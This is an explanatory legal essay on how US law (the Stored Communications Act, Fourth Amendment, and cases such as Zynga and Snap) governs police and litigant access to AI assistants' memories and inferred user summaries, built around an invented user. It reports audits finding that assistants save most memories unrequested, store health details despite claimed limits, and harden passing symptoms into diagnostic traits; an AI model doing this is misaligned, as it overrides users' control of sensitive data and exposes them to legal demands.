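# AI Assistant Memory and the Law of Subpoenas, Warrants and State Access

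## What an assistant remembers and how the law can demand it

Assistant memory is information about a user that an AI assistant keeps from one session to the next and uses in later answers. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all have this feature. Some of the stored information is in the user's own words. Much of the rest consists of a few lines that a language model wrote about the user's job, family, health, habits or plans, based on months of activity. The user may never have looked at them. An *inferred summary* is a statement that the model derived from a user's activity and that the user did not write. The *source record* is the message, file, search or screen capture behind it.

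When a company infers a summary of a user, it holds a description that the user never wrote. Police, intelligence agencies, foreign governments and the other side in a lawsuit might want it, and they do not all have the same legal tools to make the company hand it over. General guides to the subject deal with a simpler case. *How Cops Can Get Your Private Online Data* (Mir and Mackey, 2025), an explainer from the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes the US laws under which law enforcement can obtain information "that you provided to online services". Most of the hard legal questions arise because the company made the inferred summary itself, out of things the user provided.

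Consider an invented user. Over some weeks in winter she asks an assistant about nausea, then about how doctors work out due dates, then about a clinic in another state, and finally about the times of buses to the city where the clinic is. She never types the word "pregnant". (She may be asking for her sister.)

### How an assistant builds its memory

The process starts with capture, which takes in much more than typed messages. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail as possible material. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, as of October 2026, has a longer list. It covers prompts, uploads, shared screens, call and message logs, contacts, what is on the phone's screen, the address and text of pages open in the Chrome browser, and cookies and screen captures from the remote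 browser that Gemini operates when a user gives it a task. Google adds that some of the page content Gemini uses in Chrome might not be visible to the user. The bus times in the example could therefore reach the provider even if she never asked about buses, for instance from a timetable open in a tab she had shared with Gemini.

The next step is extraction, in which the software picks out facts to keep. In ChatGPT's original design, from April 2024, the model did this during a conversation by passing a short statement about the user to an internal tool named "bio". Users could trigger this by telling ChatGPT to remember something, and the model could also do it without being asked. Claude now works in a broadly similar way. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves memory during the chat as separate topics, on its own or when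 the user asks.

Two audits suggest that users rarely ask ChatGPT to save the memories it keeps about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had used their right under the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) to get their data and then donated it. It traced each of 2,050 memory entries to the message just before it and searched those messages for terms such as "remember", "store" and "note that". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained one. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) ran a similar search on the histories of 1,057 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, using trigger phrases in four languages and allowing for some misspellings. It put the share of memories saved without a request above 95%. A keyword search misses requests in unusual words, so the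 true share may be slightly lower, but it would take a great many such requests to change the conclusion.

Entries that nobody requested are not always inferences, though. Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said, so most of them restate something the user disclosed. Restating can still add something. The same team found psychological information in 52% of entries, such as one recording a user's fear of failure over big career decisions. (An AI model did this labelling, so the 52% is a rough figure.) The change that matters most for the invented user is one that Zaman and Hoque report. They found that ChatGPT's memory condensed temporary mentions of symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits, so a mention of nausea, for example, can become a condition in the user's profile.

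In Dash and colleagues' sample, 35% of participants had health information stored in the assistant's memory, although OpenAI's documentation described the system as trained not to store sensitive details unless the user asked. The 35% figure is rough because an AI model sorted the entries into the GDPR's categories of personal data, and its agreement with human annotators averaged 74% on a sample of 100 entries.

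Both audits cover the older list of saved memories. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a design that relies almost entirely on the third step, synthesis. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reviews many conversations and composes a current profile of the user. A first version had supplemented the saved list since April 2025. The new one is meant to be the foundation for all users, though some can still switch back to the list. Google's notice likewise includes "chat summaries and personalised insights" in the content that Gemini generates and Google collects. With synthesis, there is often no single message behind a given line of the profile and no moment when the user could have noticed a save.

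Dreaming also rewrites old entries as time passes. In OpenAI's example, the software later changes an entry about a planned trip to Singapore to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Such updates help with restaurant tips but can be misleading as evidence. Suppose the invented user's profile contains the words "plans to travel in March". If the software updates that line in the same way, by April the company may hold a statement that she travelled, even if she stayed at home. The text obtained also depends on when the demand arrives.

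The provider has to store the result, and it can do so as text or as an embedding. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Anthropic's announcement of the current design, describes a list of short text files that the user can open and edit. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands of them, that a model computes from a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Software commonly compares two embeddings, *u* and *v*, by the cosine of the angle between them, (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|), which is closer to 1 the more similar the meanings are. A search for "prenatal care" can therefore find a chat about nausea and due dates that contains neither word.

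Anthropic states that Claude searches past chats by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant stored text and adds it to the model's prompt. Such systems usually search with embeddings, but they can also use a keyword index. Anthropic's help page does not describe the index Claude's search uses. A provider may also attach machine-generated labels to a user or a chat, such as a topic code with a probability.

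When the user asks something new, the software retrieves stored items that look relevant and adds them to the prompt from which the model generates its answer. OpenAI says that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, and that the "Sources" list under an answer may omit some of what shaped it. Retrieval can also create more copies of this information. ChatGPT may include remembered details in its web search queries, and Google counts the model's "thinking steps" as data it collects. A guess about a pregnancy could end up in a search query or a log of the model's reasoning, as well as in the profile.

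### Four records about one user

After those weeks of questions, the provider in the example holds four kinds of record about the same woman:

- **The messages.** Her questions about nausea, due dates, the clinic and the buses, with the assistant's replies.
- **The saved fact.** "Doesn't drive", which she asked the assistant to remember so that it would stop suggesting car parks.
- **The inferred summary.** "Probably pregnant, plans to travel in March."
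- **The label or embedding.** A code such as "pregnancy, 0.87", or a list of numbers that places her chats close to other chats about pregnancy.

She wrote her side of the messages and chose the saved fact. The inferred summary contains a word she never used, connects subjects she raised on different days, and might be false. It's also very convenient for a detective, who would otherwise have to read all the messages to draw the conclusion it gives in seven words. The label is even more convenient if the detective has no suspect yet, because a database can list every user who has it.

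The summary matters most where the messages are gone, or where the law protects them better than it protects the summary. If an investigator can get the messages, the summary may add little, since anybody who has them can produce their own. Dash and colleagues trained and prompted openly available models to imitate ChatGPT's memory extraction and got entries whose meaning was about 60% similar to the real ones by their measure. When they considered running the extraction on every query, not just the ones ChatGPT had picked, still more sensitive information came out. An investigator with a warrant for the full chat history could do the same on an office computer.

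Whether the pregnancy line would exist depends on the product and its settings. Claude does not store health topics by default. A user can turn on sensitive topics, and a notice then appears each time Claude saves one. Claude never stores certain information, even on request, including criminal history, immigration status and government ID numbers. Google, by contrast, tells users that with Memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from their chats to personalise its answers. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. A filter by topic can also miss revealing details. "Plans to travel in March", with the name of a city, looks like the everyday context that Claude is supposed to keep, but next to a list of clinics it could be all that an investigator needs.

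### What the user can see, change and delete

Claude's settings page lists everything in memory by topic, and the user can read, edit or delete each entry. Gemini has a memory summary that eligible users can view, correct and delete from. ChatGPT's summary page also allows corrections, but OpenAI calls it a "high-level view" and says it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or drawn from sources the page does not display individually. A user who finds no mention of pregnancy on the page therefore cannot conclude that ChatGPT has no such information to draw on. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces later references to a subject but does not delete the original source.

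Someone else holding the phone can use these pages just as easily. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a vandalism case in which police said that the suspect gave them his passcode and agreed to a search, and that they found incriminating ChatGPT conversations on the device. With memory on, such a search could be shorter. Google suggests the prompt "What do you know about me?" to call up Gemini's summary of the user.

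Now suppose the invented user deletes her chats. In ChatGPT, that does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from them. OpenAI tells users who want a saved fact gone to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared it, and then to remove the information from the memory summary, files, connected apps and anywhere else it appears. The company may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. In Claude, memory entries stay when the conversation behind them expires or the user deletes it, and she has to remove them one at a time or reset the whole memory. (The older Claude design, which some Enterprise customers still have, does the opposite: it drops a deleted conversation from the synthesis within 24 hours.)

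Google tells users to delete a chat if they want Gemini to stop using it to personalise answers. Google does not thereby commit to erasing every insight the software has already derived from the chat. If human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes it.

A summary can outlive its source record. OpenAI designed its Atlas browser, since retired, to work this way. Atlas turned the pages a person visited into "browser memories". OpenAI said it deleted the web contents right after summarising them and the intermediate, privacy-filtered summaries within seven days, but the memories remained. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* notice adds that deleting ChatGPT chats does not delete those memories. Deleting the raw pages is decent privacy practice in most respects, but it leaves the derived statement as the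 only record. An investigator then has nothing else to ask for, and the user has lost the material that might show the statement to be wrong.

With a work account, the employer may also hold an employee's memories. Anthropic says that the owners of a Team or Enterprise account cannot view or edit an individual's memories in the product, but that administrators can export all memory under the organisation's retention policies. Someone suing the employer might therefore send the demand to it rather than to Anthropic.

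### Subpoena, court order, warrant

In the United States, two bodies of law do most of the work when the government wants data from a provider.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. It ordinarily requires a warrant when officials intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. It does not bind private litigants. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose its protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else.

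The Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986 limits when companies that carry or store electronic communications for the public may disclose their customers' data. Section 2703 of the act sets the legal process the government must use to compel disclosure. The process depends mainly on whether the data are *contents*, meaning information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, or *non-content records*, such as login times.

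| Legal process | Who issues it | What the requester must show | What the government can get with it under the SCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subpoena | A prosecutor acting for a grand jury, or an agency with its own statutory power; usually no judge | Relevance to the investigation; no probable cause | Basic subscriber data: name, address, login history, IP addresses, means of payment |
| 2703(d) order | A judge | "Specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable grounds to think the data relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | The other non-content records about the customer |
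| Warrant | A judge, on a sworn statement | Probable cause, and a particular description of what the police seek | Contents, and everything above |

A subpoena is by far the easiest legal demand to get. A federal prosecutor can issue one without anyone's approval, and the company that receives it has to go to court to object. In a civil suit, a lawyer for either side can sign one under separate rules. The relevance test is also loose, since a grand jury may ask for documents on little more than a reasonable possibility that they bear on its inquiry.

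To get a 2703(d) order, named for the subsection that creates it, investigators must give a judge facts to support the application, which rules out purely speculative requests. However, those facts need only connect the data to an investigation. A warrant requires probable cause, a higher standard that means a fair probability that evidence of a crime will be found in the particular place or account. For the invented user, a tip that a certain clinic's patients include people whom the police are investigating might support a 2703(d) order for her records. It would be weak support for a warrant because it contains no information about her.

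Officers search a house themselves when they have a warrant, but a warrant for stored data usually goes to the provider, whose employees collect the data and send it back. This makes the warrant's wording important. A warrant for "all conversations in January" may or may not cover a profile that the software rewrote in February, and the provider's legal department will have to decide. None of the three kinds of process covers the interception of messages as the user sends them. For that, federal agents need a wiretap order from a district judge, which is harder to get than a warrant (Pfefferkorn, 2026, *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement*).

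The Constitution can require a warrant where the statute does not. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had used an SCA court order to get 127 days of a suspect's phone location records. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment protected the records even though a phone company held them, and that the police had needed a warrant. Section 2703 also still allows the government to get some stored contents with less than a warrant if it notifies the user. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of emails, and large technology companies have generally insisted on one since.

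Not all AI companies have copied that policy word for word. Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, quotes OpenAI's commitment to disclose user content to law enforcement only on "a valid warrant or equivalent". xAI, which makes the Grok assistant, asks in its policy for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". That wording doesn't specify which of the three xAI would require for a chat.

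A subpoena is enough to get her name, IP addresses and login times, whatever she talked about. There is a good argument that police need a warrant for the messages. Pfefferkorn points out that courts have for more than 20 years treated the traffic between a person's browser and a company's server as electronic communications, and have treated the words people type into search engines as contents. She sees no reason to treat chatbot prompts and replies differently. The saved fact began as a prompt, so the argument should apply to it fairly well.

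The inferred summary is harder to classify. If it is the meaning of her messages in shorter form, it is contents and police need a warrant. If it is the company's own note about a customer, a 2703(d) order is enough. If the SCA does not cover the company in its role as the author of such notes, a prosecutor could try an ordinary subpoena, and any further protection would depend on whether the Fourth Amendment requires more. The label "pregnancy, 0.87" looks even more like an internal business record than the summary does, yet it reveals the same information.

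## Whether a summary counts as the contents of a communication

The Stored Communications Act does not mention summaries, profiles or inferences. Congress sorted what a provider holds about a customer into contents, other records and basic subscriber information. A judge must fit a summary such as "probably pregnant, plans to travel in March" into one of those categories or decide that the act does not cover it.

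### The three tiers

Basic subscriber information, which the government can obtain with a subpoena, is a closed list. Section 2703 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, includes in that list the "types of service utilized" as well as identity, login and payment details. A prosecutor might use the list to learn that someone subscribes to an assistant with a memory feature, but it does not include what the assistant remembers.

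The middle tier covers any "record or other information pertaining to a subscriber" except contents, with no list of specific items. An agency that obtains these records does not have to tell the customer. If an inferred summary is not contents, it probably belongs in this tier, because a statement about a user is information pertaining to that user.

The statute doesn't always require a warrant for contents. The government needs one for a message that a communication service has held in electronic storage for 180 days or less. For an older message, or one that a remote computing service holds, it can use a subpoena or a 2703(d) order if it notifies the customer first, and it can sometimes delay the notice. Oddly, the statute would let a prosecutor use a subpoena and notice to get the text of a seven-month-old chat but not a non-content note about the person who wrote the chat, which requires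 at least a 2703(d) order. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), which counts OpenAI among the companies under the act, confirms that the statute still allows subpoenas for some contents. Since *Warshak*, though, large providers have generally insisted on a warrant for contents, so in practice whether a summary counts as contents determines whether the government needs a warrant or a 2703(d) order.

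If a court treats the invented user's messages as contents and the summary as a record, a detective whose only lead is the tip about the clinic might get a 2703(d) order for the summary, even though the detective could not get a warrant for her chats. The same goes for the label "pregnancy, 0.87". The saved fact, "Doesn't drive", should be classified with the messages.

The classification also affects people who have nothing to do with the police. Section 2702, which comes just after the ban on hacking in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful access to stored communications*, forbids providers to divulge contents to anyone, apart from listed exceptions. The rule for non-content records is much looser. Judge Sandra Ikuta (2014), in *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation*, a federal appeals court decision, quotes the provision that lets a provider divulge them to anyone "other than a governmental entity". If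 the pregnancy line is only a record, the act would not stop the company from giving it to a data broker or an ex-partner's lawyer. (Other laws, or the company's own privacy policy, might.)

### Why prompts and replies are probably contents

A summary can hardly count as contents if the chats it summarizes do not. The Stored Communications Act takes its definition of an electronic communication from the Wiretap Act's *Definitions* section in the U.S. Code: "any transfer of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data, or intelligence of any nature" over a wire, radio or similar system, with a few exceptions such as tracking devices. The definition does not require that a person receive the transfer.

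Stephanie Pell and Richard Salgado build on that breadth in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (2026). Pell is a former federal prosecutor, and Salgado ran Google's responses to law enforcement for 13 years. In a passage that Pfefferkorn quotes, they argue that a user who uploads data purely for their own use is still making an electronic communication. They rely on legislative history showing that Congress knew in 1986 that much of the value of the new digital services came from letting people send data to a computer for storage or processing. Someone who enters a prompt is sending data to a computer for processing.

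Pfefferkorn reaches the same conclusion from court decisions about websites. One of the clearest is *In re Pharmatrak* (2003), which Ikuta discusses. People had filled in forms on pharmaceutical companies' websites with their medical conditions, medications and reasons for visiting, and another company intercepted what they entered. The court treated those entries as contents, although the users were writing to a web server. The case law on search terms is a bit weaker than Pfefferkorn's summary suggests. Ikuta wrote only that a search request "could constitute a communication" under some circumstances, and did not have to decide the point. But a chatbot prompt is usually easier to classify as contents than a search term, since people write to chatbots in whole sentences and explain what they want.

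The difference between the two arguments could matter to users. If the company's server is the other end of the conversation, the company looks more like the addressee of the prompt, and section 2702 lets a provider divulge contents with an addressee's consent. The trial court in *Zynga* dismissed the users' claims on a related ground, reading their complaints as alleging that the users had meant the companies to receive the communications. The appeals court affirmed for a different reason and left that question open. A lawyer for the user would do better to lead with Pell and Salgado's argument, which treats the user as storing and processing their own data and does not depend on anyone else being involved.

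Federal investigators have also acted as if the act applies. In a sworn statement supporting an application for a warrant to OpenAI, a Homeland Security agent cited sections 2703(a), (b)(1)(A) and (c)(1)(A), which are the warrant provisions for both kinds of contents and for other records. Pfefferkorn treats this as close to a concession that the government needs a warrant for chats, but she warns that the agent may have reused a template for email warrants. The citation is also weak evidence because the agent cited all three provisions without saying which one covers a prompt, and because one agent's paperwork would not stop the Justice Department from arguing something else in the next case.

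Courts have not settled whether a summary counts as the contents of a communication. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) reports no decision squarely addressing whether even a one-on-one conversation with a chatbot is a protected electronic communication. It predicts that courts will say yes, partly because Google settled *Frank v. Gaos*, a class action over search queries, but a settlement decides no legal question. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a 2026 privacy conference where a panel agreed that chats could reasonably count as contents but conceded that a court might disagree because of the act's outdated definitions. A court would ordinarily have to resolve the status of chats before ruling on an inferred summary. For now, any view about summaries rests on the text of the act and on cases about other kinds of data.

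### What the definition covers

Section 2510(8) provides that "contents" "includes any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning of that communication". Several of those words help the user.

One important word in the definition of "contents" is "includes". Congress used "means" for most of the other definitions in the section, such as "electronic communication". Lawyers usually read "means" as giving a complete definition and "includes" as leaving it open.

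The more important phrase is "any information concerning". It is wider than "the words of", and Congress attached no condition about who wrote the information. If a telephone company employee listened to a call and wrote down "she is planning to leave her husband", the note would clearly be information concerning the meaning of the call, even if the caller never saw it and never used those words. If such a note were not contents, an email company could get around the act by handing over a short summary of each message instead of the message itself.

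But the word "that" limits the definition to information about a particular communication. A statement about the user that does not depend on the meaning of any message therefore falls outside the definition, no matter how private it is.

The other helpful text is a parenthesis in sections 2702(a)(2)(A) and 2703(b)(2)(A), the provisions on remote computing services. These provisions protect communications that the provider holds "on behalf of" a customer and has received electronically from that customer. The parenthesis extends this protection to communications "created by means of computer processing of communications received" from the customer in that way. In 1986, for example, a shop might have sent its employees' hours to a firm whose computer calculated the wages and stored the results for the shop. Congress wrote the parenthesis so that material of this kind would not lose protection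 just because a computer had produced it.

An inferred summary fits part of this very well. A computer makes it by processing messages that the customer sent. The clause also uses the plural "communications", which suits a profile drawn from many chats. But two other conditions are harder to meet:

- The thing created has to be a communication itself, and a communication is a transfer. A note that sits on a server and that nobody has sent anywhere is an awkward fit. The fit improves if the user can open the note on a settings page, because the provider then transmits it to her.
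- The provider has to hold it on the customer's behalf. The shop had asked for the wages. The invented user never asked for a conclusion about pregnancy, although a company could fairly answer that it keeps the line in order to give her better replies. (The same provisions limit what else the provider may do with the data, which is a separate difficulty for AI companies.)

A model also writes the assistant's replies by processing the customer's messages, so anyone who accepts that replies are protected cannot dismiss the summary merely because a model wrote it. The remaining difference is that the provider sends the reply to the user, while the summary may not be shown to them.

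The processing clause also matters when the user has deleted her chats. Section 2703(a) protects the contents of a communication "that is in electronic storage". If the messages are gone, a prosecutor could say that the summary no longer concerns any stored communication. The processing clause avoids this problem because it covers what a computer made from communications the provider received, whether or not the provider kept them.

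Even without that clause, the prosecutor would have trouble getting the summary as a non-content record. The middle tier of section 2703 excludes all "contents of communications," including contents no longer in storage. Until 2001, it excluded only contents "covered by" the act's own rules on contents. Congress then deleted that limit but left similar words in section 2702, which governs what providers may disclose voluntarily. On a strict reading, the company might be free to sell a summary of deleted chats to a private buyer even though the summary is too close to contents for the government to get with a 2703(d) order, a result Congress probably did not intend.

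### *Zynga* and the intended message

The best authority against the user is *Zynga*, which binds the federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. When Facebook users clicked on an advertisement or a game, their browsers automatically sent a referer header containing the user's Facebook ID and the address of the page the user had been viewing. The plaintiffs alleged that Facebook and the games company Zynga had disclosed this information to advertisers and others. They gave the example of a gay user who had not come out. If that user clicked on an advertisement while viewing a support group's page, the advertiser would learn which page it was.

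Ikuta held that the header was not contents. She looked up "substance", "purport" and "meaning" in a dictionary and concluded that Congress meant a person's "intended message to another", not "record information regarding the characteristics of the message" that arises in the course of sending it. She also relied on Congress's decision in 1986 to remove the identity of the parties and the existence of the communication from the definition of contents. *Definition—"Contents"*, an archived page of the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, draws the same line between a communication's meaning and the fact that it took place.

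A prosecutor could use this, because the hypothetical user never intended to tell anyone that she was pregnant. The software inferred it from her questions. Pointing out how sensitive the inference is would not help her, since Ikuta rejected the idea that information becomes contents by being personally identifiable.

Still, the pregnancy line does not look much like the data in *Zynga*. The browser produced the referer header without regard to what the user had written. Ikuta's opinion gives the time and length of a phone call as another example of record information, and those too are produced without regard to what anyone says. The software had to process what the messages meant to produce "probably pregnant". The line is not quite the intended message, but it is closer to that than to a fact about the message's time, length or route.

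Ikuta's treatment of *Pharmatrak* supports the same conclusion. She accepted that a name and an address, which are ordinary subscriber data, had been contents when users typed them into a form. Her reasoning turned on how the company got the information, and an AI company gets a summary from what its users type. The dictionary definition of "purport" she used, "meaning conveyed, professed or implied", also helps the user a little, because questions about nausea, due dates and a clinic could well imply a pregnancy.

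If the woman was asking for her sister, the summary is wrong, but it still fits the definition, which covers information *concerning* a meaning. A prosecutor might argue that a wrong statement cannot be the meaning of anything, but the information only has to concern the meaning, as a bad translation of a letter does. It would also be strange if the need for a warrant depended on whether the summary was true, since the police could not know that before reading it.

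AI companies may not always want to make these arguments. In the privacy suit *Calhoun v. Google*, an order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) lists Google's grounds for dismissing a Wiretap Act claim, one of which is that the plaintiffs had not alleged that Google intercepted contents. A company wants "contents" to be read narrowly when its users sue it but broadly when it resists a police demand. Because the two acts share the definition, winning a narrow reading against users could weaken the company's position against the police.

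### Harder records

A summary that restates one chat, such as "asked about clinics in another state", is probably contents, because any sensible reading of "information concerning the substance" seems to include it. Judging by the ChatGPT entries that Dash and colleagues examined, most saved memories may be of roughly this kind.

A summary can draw on several chats, and no single message from the invented user means "probably pregnant". A prosecutor could stress the singular in "that communication", but the argument is weak because federal statutes by default treat the singular as including the plural. The harder question is how much the model has added. "Plans to travel in March" is close to her questions about buses. "Probably pregnant" combines her questions with general knowledge about nausea and due dates. "Likely to buy a pushchair this year" predicts her future behaviour, and the messages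 are only evidence for it. A court would probably call the travel line contents. The pregnancy line is more likely contents than not, though a judge who took the phrase "intended message" literally would disagree. A court could easily decide that the pushchair line is not contents.

**Screen activity.** If Gemini summarises a page that the user has open, the upload of the page to Google is a communication even if she types nothing, because the definition of an electronic communication includes a transfer of images or data. If she chose to share the tab, a summary of the page's text is probably contents, by the reasoning that Pell and Salgado apply to uploads. The case is weaker if the software captured the page in the background, because her role is then like that of the Facebook users whose browsers sent headers automatically. A log of page addresses alone would probably be a non-content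 record in California's federal courts, unless the addresses contained search terms.

Pages that Gemini opens in its own remote browser reach Google from the websites, but the processing clause covers only what comes from the customer. A user's lawyer would have to argue that the browser was acting for the user and that the pages are themselves communications.

The answer can also depend on where the summary is written. If software on the user's phone writes and uploads the summary, the provider has received the summary itself from the customer, so it looks more like an ordinary stored file. The same sentence could then get more protection because of where it was written, which is an odd reason to protect it more.

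A summary line such as "works nights" could be inferred entirely from the hours at which someone logs in. That line may be intrusive, but it is probably a non-content record because it doesn't concern the meaning of any message. If the model inferred it from complaints about night shifts, the same line would probably count as contents, and the company might not know which source the model had used.

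**Interest labels.** Pfefferkorn's standard example of contents is an email's subject line together with its body. A topic code on a single chat is much like a machine-written subject line, so a court should probably treat it as contents. But if an advertising or safety database labels the user "Pregnancy, 0.87" based on chats, purchases and login patterns together, that label looks like the company's own information about a customer, and a court would probably accept a 2703(d) order for it.

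The argument that an embedding of a single chat counts as contents is strong, and stronger than the argument for a label on the user. An embedding is designed to represent meaning, and anyone with the same model can use it to learn what the chat was about. It looks the least like a message because it is a list of numbers that nobody can read, but a digital recording of a phone call is also a list of numbers, and nobody doubts that it holds the contents of the call. The argument weakens if the company blends years of activity into one embedding per person, because it is then difficult to name any communication whose meaning the embedding represents.

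## Whether the statute covers an AI company that uses the data itself

The Stored Communications Act binds only two kinds of provider, not every company that holds private messages. An *electronic communication service* (ECS) lets its users send or receive electronic communications. A *remote computing service* (RCS) provides computer storage or processing to the public over an electronic communications system. Even if the line "probably pregnant, plans to travel in March" counts as contents, the act protects it only when the company holds it as an ECS or an RCS.

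A company can be a covered provider for some of its data and not for the rest. Google is an ECS for the emails that a Gmail user sends to her sister, but if she writes to Google's help desk, Google is the recipient. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* points out that the act does not restrict the government when it seeks records from someone who took part in the communication. An AI company is hard to classify because it both carries the user's messages and generates the replies.

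### Testing an assistant against the two definitions

An assistant seems to meet the ECS definition easily, since a user sends prompts through it and receives answers, but the same reasoning would cover any shop with a website. In 2005 a federal court in New York held, in a privacy suit against the airline JetBlue, that a company does not become an ECS merely because customers can exchange messages with it on its site. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI is like the airline, because its users are also exchanging messages with the company's own computers. The website cases that Pfefferkorn relies on don't fully answer this argument, because a server can receive electronic communications without its owner being an ECS.

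The comparison with an airline is weak because people write to an airline to buy a seat, whereas exchanging messages is most of what ChatGPT offers. An assistant that can also send emails for the user, or host a chat among several people, is even harder to distinguish from a messaging service. The ECS argument is therefore decent, but a court could reasonably reject it.

The RCS definition fits better, since an assistant processes prompts and its memory stores data. JetBlue offered its customers neither processing nor storage, and the same court held that it was not an RCS. Pfefferkorn reports that Pell and Salgado's 2026 paper treats AI companies as at least RCS providers, and she thinks it implies ECS status too. The conference panel Perkins Coie describes thought many chatbots are probably both. The words "to the public" in the RCS definition would exclude an assistant that an employer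 builds and runs only for its own staff.

The two definitions also matter outside this act. *The Stored Communications Act at 40* (Pervaiz, 2026) examines how they apply to services that use AI and lists other laws they help shape, including section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the CLOUD Act on cross-border demands, and two international cybercrime conventions. A judge who narrows the definitions in a dispute over one subpoena may therefore also affect surveillance law.

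The act protects contents held by an ECS only while they are in "electronic storage", which means temporary storage on the way to delivery or storage "for purposes of backup protection". A chat history can plausibly qualify as backup. *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (Pell and Salgado, 2024) cites Ninth and Fourth Circuit decisions holding that a provider stores data for backup when it keeps them so that the user can access them. But an inferred summary is not a copy of any message, so it is hard to see what it would be backing up. The summary's best claim to protection is under the RCS provisions, which extend to communications "created by means of computer processing", although Congress attached a further limit to those provisions.

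### The "solely" limit

Section 2702(a)(2)(B) protects contents that an RCS keeps "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" to the customer, and only "if the provider is not authorized to access the contents" to provide any other service. Section 2703(b)(2)(B) has the same wording for government demands.

Lawyers disagree about the word "if". On the stricter reading it means "and", so the provider must both hold the data solely for storage or processing and lack permission to use it for another service. Pell and Salgado take "if" literally. In their view, the "solely" test applies only to a provider that lacks permission for other uses, so a user who grants such permission keeps the act's protection.

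The literal reading fits the grammar better, but it produces an odd rule under which the clause would hardly ever exclude anything. A company without permission to do anything else with the data nearly always holds them solely for storage or processing, and a company with permission would face no test. Congress might have wanted the stricter rule in 1986, when a firm that calculated another company's wages had no reason to study them for its own benefit. A court is probably more likely to adopt the stricter reading, though both readings have problems.

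On the stricter reading, protection depends on what the provider is authorized to do. Users could therefore lose protection under broad terms of service even if the company never uses the permission those terms grant. Whether the statute protects assistant memory would then depend on which other uses the terms allow.

Personalisation is the easy case, because a company that keeps a summary only to give the same user better answers is processing data for that customer. The objection that the company's real purpose is to keep her subscribed is weak, since every paid storage service has that motive and Congress plainly meant to cover paid services.

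Model training is much harder for the company to defend. Because training may improve the product for everyone, it is difficult to describe as a service to the customer whose chats were used. The company could argue that training is not a "service" and so doesn't trigger the condition about authorization, but it would still have to explain how it holds the data "solely" for storage or processing. Where users can opt out of training, two people whose assistants store identical memories might have different legal protection because only one of them opted out, and neither is likely to have understood that setting as a choice about subpoenas.

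Safety review is an intermediate case. Scanning for abuse is best understood as part of running the service. Section 2702 lets a covered provider disclose contents to protect its own rights or property, and in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. Those exceptions would be of little use if a provider lost the act's coverage as soon as it could look at what it stored. Sending chats to outside reviewers is harder to justify on that basis, especially if their ratings also help to improve the model. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that workers at third-party companies review conversations without users' consent. If they are right about the lack of consent, OpenAI could at least argue that users had not authorized the access, though it would have to concede their allegation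 to do so.

Users are most likely to lose protection when the company uses their data for advertising. In *Juror Number One v. Superior Court* (2012), a California appeals court gave targeted advertising as an example of a purpose for which protection "may be lost". Pell and Salgado reply that analysing stored content to choose advertisements is still "processing", because the statute does not limit the purpose of processing. Their reading is too broad. Almost anything a computer does with data is processing, so the phrase "services other than storage or computer processing" would exclude almost nothing.

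A company may well keep one profile per user and draw on it for several of these purposes. If it uses the line about a pregnancy both to answer questions and to advertise pushchairs, the advertising use could remove the protection the line would otherwise have.

### *Snap v. Superior Court*

A California court has applied the stricter reading to two large companies. Prosecutors in San Diego charged Adrian Pina with murdering his brother Samuel in December 2021 and attempting to murder another man. Pina's public defender wanted evidence that Samuel was violent, and subpoenaed Snap, which runs Snapchat, and Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, for two years of Samuel's posts, messages and other account data. The request had some basis, because Samuel's phone contained videos of fights and his girlfriend testified that she had posted a photo of him with a gun on Snapchat.

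Snap offered basic subscriber information, and both companies said the act barred them from producing the rest. They told the trial judge they would have complied with a valid search warrant. A defendant can't get a warrant, and the prosecutor could have sought one but declined. She said she was ready for trial and called the request a "fishing expedition". The judge was troubled by this imbalance and ordered the companies to comply.

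In *Snap, Inc. v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (July 2024), the California Court of Appeal held that the act did not bar disclosure. The companies had conceded most of the case on the RCS provisions by accepting that they did not hold the data solely for storage or processing, and that their terms allowed them to use it for their own business. Snap told the court that its users had agreed it could review their content "at any time and for any reason". Snap also argued for a literal reading of "if", which the court concluded "makes little sense".

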